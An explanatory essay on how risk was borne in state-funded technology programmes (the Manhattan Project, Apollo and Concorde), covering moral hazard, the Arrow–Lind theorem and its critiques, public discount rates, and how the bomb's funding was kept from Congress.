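# Who Bears the Risk in State-Funded Technology: The Manhattan Project, Apollo and Concorde

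## What risk-bearing means, and the three programmes in outline

When an expensive and unproven technology fails, somebody loses the money spent on it. Who loses it depends on arrangements made before the work began: who owned the project, who lent to it, what the contracts promised, and whether a government had agreed to pay. In economics, bearing risk means standing to lose or gain when a project turns out differently from what its backers expected. Private investors bear the risk of most new products, but in the twentieth century governments took on the risk of some very large technology projects. These included the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, the Apollo programme, which landed astronauts on the Moon, and Concorde, the Anglo-French airliner that carried passengers at twice the speed of sound.

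### Four kinds of risk

Technical risk is the chance that nobody can make a technology work. If a firm funded the attempt, its shareholders lose first, because they receive only what is left after the firm has paid everyone else it owes. Its lenders lose next if the failure bankrupts the firm. If a government funded the attempt, taxpayers bear the loss.

Cost risk is the chance that the technology works but costs more than the estimate. The contract matters most for this kind of risk. Under a fixed-price contract, the builder receives an agreed sum whatever the work costs, so an overrun reduces the builder's profit and then its capital. Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the customer pays the builder's allowable costs, usually with a fee on top, so the customer bears the overrun, which on a state project means the taxpayer does.

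A machine can also work at the promised cost but attract too few buyers or users. The maker and its financial backers carry this demand risk unless customers commit in advance, which they are often slow to do. By 1967 sixteen airlines had taken 74 "options" on Concorde. Kenneth Owen notes in *Concorde* (2002) that these only reserved places in the delivery queue. Sir George Edwards of the British Aircraft Corporation, which was building the aircraft, called them "phoney orders".

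Third-party harm is injury or loss to people who are not the payer, contractor or customer, such as a family living under the flight path of a noisy aircraft. These bystanders bear the harm themselves unless the law or an agreement moves it to someone else. A court may make the firm pay, but the firm may have insurance or a government indemnity, which is a promise to cover another party's losses or legal liabilities.

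### Why a firm may refuse a good bet

Suppose a firm's owner has £100 million and can spend £84 million of it developing a new machine. The machine has an even chance of working. If it works, it brings in £180 million; otherwise it brings in nothing. The expected receipts (the sum of each outcome times its probability) are £90 million, so the project makes an average profit of £6 million. An investor who could make hundreds of separate bets like this would do well to take them all.

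An owner with only one such bet may well refuse it. The project leaves the owner with either £16 million or £196 million, and the fall from £100 million to £16 million may hurt more than the rise to £196 million would please. This is risk aversion. One textbook way to quantify it is to measure a person's satisfaction by the square root of their wealth in millions of pounds. Failure then scores 4 and success 14, an average of 9, while keeping the £100 million scores 10, so the owner refuses. A certain £81 million would also score 9, but average wealth after the gamble is £106 million. The £25 million difference is the risk premium, the sum a person would give up to swap an uncertain return for its average value.

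Now suppose a government promises to refund the £84 million if the machine fails. The owner accepts, since the worst that can happen is to end up with the original £100 million. But the promise also changes how the owner runs the project. Suppose another £12 million of testing, which the guarantee does not cover, would raise the chance of success from 50 to 60 per cent. Those ten points are worth £18 million on average, a tenth of £180 million, so the tests are worth their price. But with the guarantee, success leaves the owner only £96 million better off than failure. The owner would gain a tenth of that, or £9.6 million, from the tests, and so skips them. The other £8.4 million would have gone to the government, which would have been less likely to have to pay the refund. Economists use the term moral hazard for this weaker incentive to avoid a loss that falls on someone else. The guarantee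 gets the machine built, but the owner and the government together make an average profit of £6 million, when £12 million was possible.

The economist Kenneth Arrow (1962) used reasoning of this kind in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* to explain why private firms are likely to spend too little on invention. He began with an imaginary economy in which people can insure against every possible event. Production is then separate from risk-bearing, so a firm that is good at making things need not also be good at absorbing losses. Real markets cover far fewer events, partly because of moral hazard. A fire insurer will not cover goods for more than they are worth, because the owner would then have a motive for arson. Inventions are harder to insure, since their success depends on "an inextricable tangle of objective uncertainties and decisions of the entrepreneurs"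 and nobody can easily tell bad luck from poor effort.

The stock market helps spread risk because an investor can hold small stakes in many companies. But managers who own little of the firm do not collect the full reward for their good decisions, so spreading the risk also weakens their incentive to make them. A large corporation can also act as its own insurer by running many small projects. Arrow thought this an imperfect solution, and it does not work for a single project as big as the corporation.

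He gave another reason, which doesn't depend on how willing firms are to take risks. Research produces information, and it is hard to stop other people from using information without paying. Someone who discovers that a metal resists heat will struggle to charge everyone who uses that fact, and will find it even harder to charge a rival who tests related metals because of it. A benefit that reaches people who didn't pay for the work is called a spillover. When spillovers are large, a project can benefit society by more than it costs and still lose money for the firm that undertakes it. Arrow also held that government has "superior risk bearing ability", a claim that he and Robert Lind later turned into a theorem.

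Private investors refuse projects that would lose money on average as well as worthwhile projects they find too risky. The two refusals look the same from outside, so a refusal alone does not show that a project is good. Henry Brooke had warned of Concorde's financial risks in June 1962, as Chief Secretary to the Treasury. When the British Cabinet considered the aircraft that November, he was worried that neither the manufacturers nor the state-owned airline BOAC would put in money of their own. A supporter of Concorde could call that the underinvestment Arrow described. Brooke, who did not think the aircraft commercially viable, could explain it more simply as a refusal to back a project likely to lose money.

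### The three programmes

The Manhattan Project was the American wartime effort to build an atomic bomb, prompted by fear that Germany would build one first. *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), an official history from the US Department of Energy, follows it from a committee that President Franklin Roosevelt set up in October 1939 and a first outlay of $6,000 in February 1940. The Army took charge in 1942, and from that September Leslie Groves, an engineer officer who had built the Pentagon, ran the project. Roosevelt approved full-scale plants on 28 December 1942. University scientists did the research, and industrial firms such as the chemical company DuPont designed and built factories. The main difficulty was making enough uranium-235 or plutonium, the two materials that could fuel a bomb, when nobody had produced either in quantity. DuPont's managers told Groves in late 1942 that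 mass production of plutonium by 1945 was possible at best, and that the chances were low. The project tested its first device in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. American aircraft dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August and a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki three days later.

Apollo began as a plan to fly around the Moon. In spring 1961 President John F. Kennedy changed the goal to landing a man there by the end of the decade. The United States then had 15 minutes' experience of human spaceflight, according to NASA's *A Historic Meeting on Spaceflight*. The purpose was political. The John F. Kennedy Library's *Transcript of Presidential Meeting in the Cabinet Room of the White House* records Kennedy telling James Webb, the head of the space agency NASA, in November 1962 that "I'm not that interested in space", and that only the hope of overtaking the Soviet Union justified such spending. At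 the same meeting Webb spoke of "real unknowns" about whether people could live in weightlessness, and Jerome Wiesner, the president's science adviser, said, "We don't know a damn thing about the surface of the Moon." NASA managed the programme, and private contractors did most of the work. According to *Gearing Up for Project Apollo*, contractors employed 376,700 people in 1965, ten times as many as in 1960, while NASA itself had 36,000 civil servants in 1966. A launch-pad fire in January 1967 killed three astronauts and delayed the programme by more than a year. The first landing was in July 1969, and five more followed by the end of 1972.

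Concorde was a civil aircraft for sale to airlines. On 29 November 1962, Britain and France signed a treaty to develop and produce it. The treaty, published in the UK Government's *Agreement regarding the Development and Production of a Civil Supersonic Transport Aircraft* (1963), required the two countries to share the work, government expenditure and sales proceeds equally. The British Aircraft Corporation and Sud Aviation of France built the airframe, and Bristol Siddeley and the French firm SNECMA developed the engines. A committee of officials from both countries supervised them. On the day of the signing, Julian Amery, the British Minister of Aviation, told the House of Commons that the aircraft had every chance of winning "a substantial part of the world market for supersonic airliners" and ought to be ready for airlines by 1970 (Hansard, 1962). Passenger services began in January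 1976. The factories built 16 production aircraft, and Owen reckons that the two governments in effect gave away 14 of them, seven each to British Airways (BOAC's successor) and Air France. An Air France Concorde crashed near Paris in 2000, and the type was retired three years later, according to the History of Government blog's *Concorde’s first British test flight, 50 years on* (2019).

### One customer or many

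The state paid for the bomb and the Moon landing and was the only customer for each. Taxpayers carried the technical risk and most of the cost risk, but no one had to find a buyer afterwards. Even so, the result might not be worth having. Groves wanted a bomb in time for use in the war, and one finished in 1947 would have been too late, however well it worked. Kennedy told Webb that reaching the Moon second would be "like being second any time". The date of success mattered to both programmes somewhat as sales matter to a commercial product, since a rival could make the achievement worth much less.

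Concorde's backers faced technical risk too. Owen writes that in 1962 it was by no means certain that anyone could build a supersonic airliner. Concorde's makers did build one and it flew well, but it failed as a business. A June 1964 note in The National Archives' *Briefing notes for the Prime Minister Alec Douglas-Home on Concorde* (1964) says, "The return for this vast expenditure will depend on sales." Nobody in government had given Parliament a figure for the sales required. When an opposition MP asked Amery in 1962 how many aircraft the makers would have to sell to break even, the minister answered that it depended on a number of factors, chiefly whether there was a competitor.

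By March 1974 the two national airlines had ordered nine Concordes, and there were no other orders. Tony Benn, then Secretary of State for Industry, told the Commons that the two countries would recover none of the development cost, and that the likely selling price would not even cover the cost of production and of supporting sales (Hansard, 1974).

Both airlines belonged to the state. In 1962 the British government agreed to underwrite BOAC's commitment to the aircraft until flight trials showed whether it suited the airline. Ministers had expected the manufacturers to finance production, but in 1966 the government admitted that they would not. Taxpayers had paid to develop Concorde and also backed its only customers, so private shareholders bore little of the demand risk when other airlines did not buy it.

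### What they cost

The headline costs of the three programmes cover different things. Brookings, the Washington research institution, puts the Manhattan Project at $1.89 billion to the end of 1945, while Gosling gives approximately $2.2 billion by the end of the war. On the Brookings figures, 63 per cent of the money went to Oak Ridge in Tennessee, the site of the uranium plants, and only 4 per cent to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, so the risk lay mostly in factories.

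The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* uses NASA's budget documents to put Apollo's cost at $25.8 billion between 1960 and 1973, or about $309 billion in 2025 dollars. Including the earlier Gemini flights and the robotic Moon probes raises the total to $28 billion.

Benn's figure of £1,070 million for Concorde was an estimate of the joint cost of development, excluding losses on production. It restates spending from different years at January 1974 prices, so it is larger than the cash the two treasuries had paid out. Hansard (1975) shows £853 million spent on development by the end of 1974, at each year's prices, of which £436 million was British.

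| Programme | Cost | Main uncertainty at approval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | About $1.9 billion to the end of 1945, in money of the time | Whether anyone could make enough uranium-235 or plutonium before the war ended | One test explosion and two bombs dropped on Japan, July–August 1945 |
| Apollo | $25.8 billion, 1960–1973, in money of the time | Whether a crew could survive the flight and land on an unknown surface, ahead of the Soviet Union | Six landings, 1969–1972 |
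| Concorde | £1,070 million for joint development, estimated in 1974 at January 1974 prices | Whether enough airlines would buy it | 16 production aircraft, with orders only from the two national airlines; in service 1976–2003 |

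## Can a state carry risk more cheaply than a firm?

In *Uncertainty and the Evaluation of Public Investment Decisions* (1970), Arrow and Lind showed that, under certain conditions, the cost of a risk almost disappears when a very large number of people each bear a very small share of it. A government can then judge a risky project by its average return alone. This result, known as the Arrow–Lind theorem, has influenced how governments around the world value their investments, though economists still argue about it.

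### Dividing one gamble among many people

Suppose a government project will bring in an uncertain net return X, and n taxpayers share it equally through their tax bills, so that each gains or loses X/n. To isolate the cost of the risk, let X average zero. A taxpayer has other income Y and a utility function U, which converts income into satisfaction, as the square root did for the owner of the new machine. Her risk premium π is the sum she would pay to avoid the gamble, so

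U(Y − π) = average value of U(Y + X/n)

When the gamble is small, a Taylor series gives a good approximation to both sides. The left side is roughly U(Y) − π·U′(Y), where U′ is the satisfaction that an extra pound brings. The right side is roughly U(Y) + ½·U″(Y)·Var(X)/n². Here U″ is the rate at which U′ changes as income rises, and Var(X), the variance, is the average squared distance of X from its mean. Equating the two sides gives

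π ≈ ½ · A · Var(X) / n²

where A = −U″/U′ is the taxpayer's absolute risk aversion. It is larger for people whose satisfaction from an extra pound falls off quickly.

The result depends on the square of n. If the number of taxpayers doubles, each takes half as big a share, and half the share costs only a quarter of the premium. Twice as many people then pay a quarter as much each, so the total falls by half:

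n · π ≈ ½ · A · Var(X) / n

As n grows, this total shrinks towards zero.

Suppose a project has equal chances of gaining and losing £2 billion. If 50 million taxpayers share it equally, each gains or loses £40. With absolute risk aversion (A) of 0.0001, a plausible figure for somebody with £20,000, each would pay 8p to avoid the gamble, a total premium of £4 million. If the project instead belongs to 1,000 owners with £10 million each, each gains or loses £2 million, a fifth of their wealth. Rich people mind a given loss less, so A for the owners is set at 0.0000002, which makes them exactly as averse as the taxpayers to losing a given fraction of their wealth. Each owner would still pay £400,000 to avoid the gamble. Their total premium is £400 million, a hundred times the taxpayers'.

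If the project returned £100 million on average, with the same £2 billion swing either way, it would be worth about £96 million to the taxpayers, but the thousand owners would turn it down.

Arrow and Lind attribute their result to spreading the risk of any one investment among a large number of people, in a passage that Gardner (1979) quotes in *The Arrow-Lind Theorem in a Continuum Economy*. They ruled out the explanation many later writers give, that a government runs enough projects for good luck on some to make up for bad luck on others. Gollier (2023) explains the theorem this way in *The welfare cost of ignoring the beta*, as do Freeman and Groom (2026) in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, a study that the British Treasury commissioned of its own appraisal rules. The distinction matters for a programme like Apollo, because the United States had no set of similar programmes to offset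 its risk. The theorem can hold for a single project if each person's share is small. Apollo's $25.8 billion came to about $130 for each of some 200 million Americans, or roughly $9 a year.

### What spreading leaves alone

Arrow and Lind took a project's average return and range of outcomes as given. They did not argue that officials choose good projects or keep costs down, and their mathematics supports neither claim. If the £2 billion gamble loses £300 million on average, fifty million taxpayers bear a total cost of about £304 million, and adding more taxpayers can never bring it below £300 million. Concorde's £1,070 million development cost came to about £10 for each person in Britain and France, which few people would have noticed, but the two countries had still lost the whole sum.

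Bad management can cancel the state's advantage. In the worked example, taxpayers carry the risk for £396 million less than the thousand owners do, so the advantage would be gone if contractors working at the government's expense spent £400 million more than private owners would have allowed. Over-optimistic estimates also do harm, because they lead the state to approve projects whose true average return is negative. Spreading the risk may make both problems worse, since a taxpayer with £10 at stake has little reason to find out how officials spent it.

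### Returns that follow incomes

In *A Note on the Arrow-Lind Theorem* (1977), the economists Lucien Foldes and Ray Rees set out the theorem's conditions and proved it more simply. The government must receive all the project's benefits and pay all its costs, passing on the net result through taxes. Each person's share must shrink towards nothing as the population grows. The return must also be statistically independent of the income people would have had without the project, so that knowing one doesn't help predict the other.

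Foldes and Rees thought the independence condition unrealistic for infrastructure and basic industries, whose returns rise and fall with national income. To see what happens when it fails, let the taxpayer's other income Y be uncertain too. Then

Var(Y + X/n) = Var(Y) + 2·Cov(X, Y)/n + Var(X)/n²

Cov(X, Y), the covariance, is positive when the project tends to do well in the years when the taxpayer does well. Taxpayers face Var(Y) with or without the project, so the project adds only the other two terms. Multiplying those by ½·A, and then by the number of taxpayers, gives

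total premium ≈ A·Cov(X, Y) + ½·A·Var(X)/n

Arrow and Lind showed that the second term is negligible. The first term does not contain n, so it stays the same size however many people share the project.

Suppose each of the 50 million taxpayers earns £21,000 in a good year and £19,000 in a bad one, and the project makes £2 billion in good years and loses £2 billion in bad ones. The covariance term is then £200 million and the variance term £4 million. With 100 million taxpayers, the variance term would fall to £2 million but the covariance term would stay the same. Perfect correlation between incomes and the project's returns is an extreme case, but a correlation of only a quarter would still leave a covariance term of £50 million.

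The covariance can also be negative, and then the risk makes a project more valuable. The OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment*, a manual for officials, gives the example of a farmer who has a one in five chance of a flood each year and earns £4,000 if it comes and £5,000 if it doesn't. Flood defences would bring the farmer a net £350 in a flood year and cost £100 in any other, an average loss of £10 a year. But because the money comes when the farmer is poorest, the defences are also worth £15 as insurance, assuming a standard degree of risk aversion, less £3.40 for the variability of their own payoff. After the £10 average loss, they leave the farmer £1.60 better off.

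By this reasoning the atomic bomb was like a flood defence, because it would have been worth most to Americans when they were in the worst trouble, with Germany close to a bomb of its own. Concorde looks more like the infrastructure that worried Foldes and Rees. People buy expensive air tickets, and airlines buy expensive aircraft, when incomes are rising. Any profit would probably have reached taxpayers in good years, so a government that accounted for risk properly should have valued that profit at less than its average.

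### Taxes, and things that cannot be divided

Foldes and Rees found that the tax system can make the theorem fail even when a project has no connection with the economy. Arrow and Lind in effect assumed that the government gives each taxpayer a fixed share of the return, but a real government would be more likely to change a tax rate. Suppose a project returns £1 billion on average, and the Treasury uses it to cut income tax for the same 50 million people by a thousandth of their income. A taxpayer who doesn't know whether their income will be £22,000 or £18,000 gains £22 in the first case and £18 in the second. Because the gain is larger when they need it less, each taxpayer values the tax cut at about 40p below its £20 average, a difference of £20 million across the country.

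That is 2 per cent of the return, which is hardly a reason to reject a good project, though doubling the swings in income would raise it to 8 per cent. It is a more serious objection to the proof. Apart from some special cases they thought unappealing, Foldes and Rees could guarantee independence only if the project's income is untaxed and the government keeps none of it to pay for public spending. Concorde did not meet these conditions, because the treaty divided the proceeds of sales between the two governments. Foldes and Rees added that taxes might also create the opposite link, with project benefits arriving when disposable incomes are low. Applying the theorem would then undervalue public projects.

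Some benefits are not divided among the population. If a country is safer from attack, each resident enjoys the whole of the extra safety, however many residents there are. Economists call such a benefit a public good. Suppose a defence project has equal chances of leaving every resident better or worse off by the equivalent of £200. On the earlier figures, each would pay £2 to avoid the uncertainty, which makes £100 million for 50 million people and £200 million for 100 million. The total cost of the risk therefore grows with the population, whereas under the theorem it should shrink. The bomb was a public good in this sense, and so was whatever prestige Americans drew from the Moon landing. The same reasoning applies to shared harms such as radioactive fallout, which is no weaker for one person because it also reaches others.

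The theorem also fails when the gains or losses fall on a small group, such as households under a flight path. Arrow and Lind assumed that the government would compensate every loss, but acknowledged that this was unrealistic.

A country can also be too small or too poor for spreading risk among taxpayers to help much. Hochrainer and Pflug (2009), in *Natural Disaster Risk Bearing Ability of Governments*, compare Germany's 2002 floods with Hurricane Mitch in Honduras. The floods did about €9.2 billion of direct damage, and German taxpayers supplied more money for repairs than the country needed. Mitch did $2 billion of damage, or about $320 for each of Honduras's 6.2 million people. More than half of them lived below the poverty line, and extra taxes on that scale were not feasible.

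Hochrainer and Pflug also make a more technical point about the smooth curve behind the formula for π. A small gamble on a smooth curve costs very little, because the gain nearly offsets the loss, but they argue that for damage to infrastructure the curve can have a kink. A planner with less money builds a slightly smaller road network that still works well, whereas a storm that destroys one link can strand the roads on either side of it. Losing a pound's worth of road therefore hurts more than spending an extra pound on roads helps. If each pound lost counts twice as much as each pound gained, a taxpayer would pay £10 to avoid an even chance of gaining or losing £40, and 50 million taxpayers would pay £500 million. With 100 million taxpayers, the stakes fall to £20 each and the premium to £5, so the total is still £500 million. People probably do not feel so strongly about £40 on a tax bill.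 The argument is more convincing for disasters, where the kink comes from the broken roads and needs no assumption about psychology.

### Whether shareholders can do the same

The comparison with a thousand rich owners favoured the state, since large companies can have far more owners. If five million savers, each with the taxpayers' attitude to risk, held the project through their pensions, each would stand to gain or lose £400 and the total premium would be £40 million. Sharpe and Tani, in *Size matters*, note that finance theorists had long known the same result for insurance syndicates, which come closer to ignoring risk as they take on members.

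Michael Spackman, a former editor of the British government's appraisal guidance, argues in *Social discounting and the cost of public funds* (2025) that Arrow and Lind's main argument showed no significant difference between tax funding and the stock market. They wrote just before most economists learned of the capital asset pricing model, in which an investor with a wide spread of shares hardly suffers from the bad luck of any one company. But Arrow and Lind thought that financial markets share risk badly in practice, partly because some kinds of insurance don't exist. Both views can be right, for different projects. The state has only a small advantage over a company with millions of shareholders who each own a little of everything, but a large one over a manufacturer that would have to stake its survival on one aircraft.

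Shareholders cannot diversify away the risk of a slump that hits every company at once, so they expect a reward for bearing it. In Britain, shares now return about 5 per cent a year more than safe government bonds, a gap called the equity premium. The main dispute about public projects is whether taxpayers should expect a similar reward.

Deborah Lucas, a financial economist at MIT, thinks governments should judge public investments by the return that investors demand from similar private ventures. In *Reflections on What Financial Economics Can and Can't Teach Us*, she calls it an error to treat the interest rate on government borrowing as the cost of public investment, as many officials do. Lenders accept a low rate because the government will repay them whether or not the project succeeds. If it fails, taxpayers make up the difference through higher taxes or poorer services. They are in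 effect "conscripted equity holders", and the rate paid to lenders, who carry almost no risk, does not measure the cost of the risk that taxpayers bear. By the same reasoning, a guarantee that pays out mainly in slumps costs more than its average payout.

Spackman agrees that a project is worth less if its benefits rise and fall with incomes, but he thinks the correction for this is generally trivial. Standard theory explains only about a tenth of the equity premium, and he attributes much of the rest to conditions specific to stock markets, such as investors' fear of losing money over periods shorter than a working lifetime. These conditions don't apply to taxpayers, who have no share price to watch. He counts the harm that taxes do to the wider economy separately, as a mark-up on each pound of public spending.

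A calculation by Lucas shows why the two sides are so far apart. In a simple model, the reward for risk is a measure of risk aversion multiplied by the variance of consumption. If risk aversion is 5, the reward is 0.3 per cent a year when consumption typically varies by 2.5 per cent, as a whole nation's does, and 5 per cent when it varies by 10 per cent, as one person's typically does. Lucas takes this as a reason to trust market prices over models. But much of what moves one person's consumption, such as illness or a lost job, has nothing to do with how a public project turns out, so the larger figure probably overstates what taxpayers should charge for bearing the project's risk. The smaller figure does not reflect the fact that a recession does most of its damage to the minority who lose their jobs.

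Even a government indifferent to risk would have a reason to avoid some gambles, because higher taxes discourage work and investment, and the harm grows faster than the tax rate. *Fiscal Risk and the Portfolio of Government Programs* uses this to show that extra spending is especially harmful when total spending is already high. An overrun during a war or a banking crisis therefore does more harm than the same overrun in a quiet year.

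### The price of risk in official appraisal

Governments mostly deal with all this through the discount rate, the annual percentage by which they mark down future benefits to compare them with money spent today. Economists who want to charge for risk usually add to it:

discount rate = risk-free rate + β × risk premium

A project's beta, β, is the percentage by which its benefits rise when national consumption rises by 1 per cent. According to Gollier, France discounts a project's benefits at a risk-free rate of 2.5 per cent plus beta times a risk premium of 2 per cent. A benefit of €100 million in 30 years is then worth €48 million today if beta is zero and €27 million if it is one. If beta is minus one, so that the project's benefits are larger when consumption is lower, it is worth €86 million.

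Arrow and Lind proved their result for projects with a beta of zero. *The relevance and the limits of the Arrow-Lind Theorem*, which Gollier wrote with Luc Baumstark, accepts the risk-free rate for such projects, provided a large population shares the benefits. Gollier objects that officials use one rate for everything, and so build too many projects that pay off in booms and too few that protect people in a disaster. In his model of an economy that can choose among many investments of differing risk, using a single rate does as much harm as a permanent cut of 15 to 45 per cent in consumption. That estimate assumes the whole economy, including private investors, makes the same mistake, so it does not measure the harm from the public sector alone.

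In early 2023 Gollier could name only one country, France, that required discount rates to fully reflect each project's risk. Norway had tried this between 1997 and 2012, with rates from 3.5 to 8 per cent. An official report then recommended a single rate of 4 per cent, because estimating each project's risk let interested parties choose assumptions that suited them. The Netherlands compromises, with a general rate of 2.25 per cent, a lower rate for fixed costs and a higher one for benefits that depend strongly on the state of the economy. Gollier's case for separate rates is right in theory, but the promoters of a new airport, for example, have an incentive to estimate a low beta, and outsiders will struggle to prove them wrong.

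Britain based its discount rate on private-sector returns until 2003, when, according to HM Treasury, it switched to a measure of how society values present against future consumption. The new rate of 3.5 per cent included 2 points for the expectation that future people will be richer, half a point for a preference for having things sooner, and 1 point for the chance of a catastrophe. Freeman and Groom reviewed the rate in 2026 and wrote that the latest evidence "makes it difficult to support the Arrow-Lind theorem". They recommended 3 per cent, with a risk-free rate of 2 per cent and 1 point added because public projects tend to do well when the economy does.

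That last 1 per cent falls between the two sides of the argument about shares. Freeman and Groom got about 0.5 per cent from a model of social welfare that allows for rare disasters, and 1.9 per cent from financial market evidence. They advised against separate rates for most projects, since Britain has little good evidence on their betas. The main exception is for projects whose benefits come when the country is in serious trouble, such as preparations for a pandemic, which would get a rate of 1.5 per cent. Protection in wartime also qualifies, so a bomb project might too.

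The government cut the headline rate to 3 per cent in the Budget of November 2026. It accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and another five in part, according to the University of York (2026), where Freeman works. A benefit of £100 million in 30 years is now worth £41 million in a British appraisal, up from £36 million.

Freeman and Groom would not use the standard discount rate for the largest projects, because some could change the economy's growth rate, which the discount rate takes as given. For these projects they recommend a full study of who gains and who loses, in good times and bad.

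## How public money was committed before anyone knew the project would work

The methods that Freeman and Groom reviewed start from an estimate of what a project will cost and what it will be worth. The American officials who funded the first atomic bombs had no reliable figure for either. Vannevar Bush, the engineer who directed the government's wartime research, put the cost of the programme in the order of $400 million in his *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* of 15 December 1942. He added in the same paragraph that nobody could yet estimate the exact amount "even approximately". Roosevelt approved the programme 13 days later.

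### From $6,000 to $400 million

The government's first commitments to uranium research were very small. In February 1940 the Army and Navy provided $6,000 for materials, mainly so that Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard at Columbia University could find out whether uranium would sustain a chain reaction. Gosling notes that Fermi had seen "little likelihood of an atomic bomb" the year before. By November 1940 the physicists had spent about $3,200, and Columbia received a one-year contract for $40,000. By November 1941 the government had approved sixteen projects costing about $300,000 in all, according to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official account published in August 1945. By comparison, the radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had a budget of several million dollars. If the uranium work had failed at this stage, the loss would have been less than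 a quarter of a cent per American.

In December 1941 Bush told the vice-president and the Secretary of War that the physics, the engineering plans and some pilot plants would cost four or five million dollars. Five months later his colleague James Conant, a chemist, estimated that taking all five known production methods to full scale would commit the government to $500 million, about a hundred times as much. Conant thought there was virtually no limit to what the country should spend if atomic bombs would decide the war, but that there was a limit if they would merely add to its other weapons. Smyth records that no one knew how effective the bombs would be.

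Bush's December 1942 report dropped one method and reduced another to a small plant. He allotted $150 million to a plant that would separate uranium-235 by diffusion, $100 million to reactors that would make plutonium, $20 million to heavy water and $10 million to a small electromagnetic plant. That left about $120 million for everything else, including ore and running the factories.

Much of the physics was still unsettled. Since June, the estimated amount of uranium-235 or plutonium needed for a usable bomb had risen from between 5 and 10 kilograms to as much as 25, which meant building larger plants. Physicists put the probability that uranium-235 would explode at 95 per cent or better. Bush warned that plutonium might not explode at all. To be confident either way, physicists would need about half a kilogram of it, which would itself be expensive to make. Bush thought there was a good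 chance that the plants would be producing bombs by the end of June 1945, but an extremely small chance that they would be before June 1944.

The Army had $85 million in hand and needed another $315 million. Bush recommended that the Army's Chief of Engineers sign contracts for more money than he had, pay the contractors out of any funds he controlled, and refill those funds after Congress voted the rest. Congress would then be deciding whether to replace money the Army had already promised or spent.

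Gosling, who gives the sum in Bush's report as $500 million, argues that no single decision created the project and that Roosevelt's approval followed from commitments he had been making since 1939. That is a fair account of the politics, but the money at stake did change. Until December 1942 Roosevelt could have abandoned the project for a loss of not much more than $85 million. Once contractors started on the full-scale plants, the cost of failure grew every month.

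### Seven members out of 531

Under the US Constitution, the government may spend only money that Congress has appropriated. Bush wanted Congress to appropriate the money without discussing the project, and he wrote to Roosevelt that defending the request before an appropriations committee would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy". According to Wellerstein (2011), in *Origins of the Nuclear Black Budget*, Bush also doubted that any committee would see the bomb as a worthwhile gamble rather than science fiction. Keeping the project from Congress therefore reduced the risk that its funding would be refused, as well as protecting it from German spies.

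At first the Army paid for the project out of money Congress had voted for its engineers in general. This worked while the sums were modest. According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, an official history, the project's leaders decided they would have to tell someone in Congress once they estimated that they would need at least $600 million for the year beginning in July 1944.

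On 18 February 1944 Bush, the Secretary of War Henry Stimson and the Army's Chief of Staff, General George Marshall, briefed Sam Rayburn, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, and the House leaders of the two parties. Stimson covered the project's history and cost, Bush explained the science, and Marshall described what atomic bombs might do for Allied strategy. In June Stimson and Bush repeated the briefing for four senators: the two party leaders and the two senior members of the subcommittee on military appropriations. All seven legislators, out of the 531 members of Congress, promised their support and agreed to keep the purpose of the money out of public discussion.

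Catie Edmondson, a congressional reporter, reconstructed these events for the New York Times in January 2024. In an interview, Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, she described how $800 million passed through Congress in 1944 under the heading "expediting production". She had searched the floor debates in both chambers and found nobody who questioned the item. The historian Barton Bernstein complained that she had mostly rediscovered what scholars already knew and had made errors. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *How Not To Do History, by The New York Times* (2024) quotes his critique with approval.

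A friendlier response on the blog Peacefare (2024) added that wartime military bills were lump sums with very few separate items, so most members of Congress knew little about most military spending. Hiding the bomb's funding in such a bill did not take much ingenuity. It was more unusual for the leaders of both parties to agree to head off questions about it.

Other members of Congress knew that the Army was building something large. Robert Patterson, the Under Secretary of War, described the position to Stimson in a memorandum of 25 February 1945 (War Department, *Manhattan District*, 1945). The project employed 120,000 people, and members were hearing from their constituents about waste and expensive housing. Patterson and Marshall had mentioned the project in general terms at closed hearings. Two weeks before the memorandum, Patterson had told a House subcommittee that the project had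 cost $1.2 billion so far. He had then refused to answer several questions, and the members had not objected.

Senator Harry Truman led a committee investigating waste in the war effort. The committee decided to visit the plutonium works near Pasco, Washington State, but the War Department refused. Stimson persuaded Truman to drop his inquiry, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project*. Truman received a full account only in April 1945, after Roosevelt's death made him president.

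Albert Engel, a Republican from Michigan on the House Appropriations Committee, paid for his own trips to inspect military sites. On 24 February 1945 he told Patterson that he would demand an investigation unless he learned more. Patterson answered that this was the country's most secret and most important project, that Bush and the best industrial companies were behind it, and that he did not himself know its nature. If that was true, Patterson, who supervised the "expediting production" fund, could not have told Congress what it was buying.

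Two of Engel's colleagues suggested showing him a rough table of the Army's spending on land, housing, roads and factories. In *General Leslie Groves's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 1965), Groves recalled spending an afternoon with Stimson on a letter meant to stop Engel from making a speech about waste. Stimson and Congressman John Taber persuaded Engel not to object on the floor of the House, in return for a promised visit. In May, Engel and four other members of the Appropriations Committee spent two days at Oak Ridge and came away ready to support the next year's request.

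A congressman might learn from a table of costs and a guided tour whether the Army was overpaying for roads, but these were little help in judging whether the bomb would work, or whether the country still needed it after Germany surrendered that same month.

Secrecy removed the risk that Congress would stop funding the Manhattan Project before the work was done, but taxpayers stood to lose the same money whether or not Congress knew about it. The War Department withheld the information legislators needed to make a decision, so Bush's cost estimate could grow about fivefold without a public vote on whether to continue.

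### The $20 billion estimate

Kennedy asked Congress for the money in public in 1961, saying there was no sense in choosing the Moon unless the country would "bear the burdens to make it successful". Congress voted the first funds with enthusiasm, but James Webb at NASA expected the enthusiasm to fade.

According to *Gearing Up for Project Apollo*, NASA's initial estimates were already about $20 billion to the end of the decade, and Webb then stretched them as far as he could. In 1963 he projected more than $35 billion for all of NASA's work to 1970, because he thought Congress would probably cut some of his requests and he wanted to be able to finish Apollo anyway. On this account, the margin was meant to protect against congressional cuts at least as much as against engineering trouble. In a popular version of the story, NASA's staff brought Webb an estimate of roughly half the eventual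 $20 billion, and he doubled it, calling the difference an administrator's discount for his engineers' optimism. NASA's own histories support the general idea that he added a margin better than they support these details.

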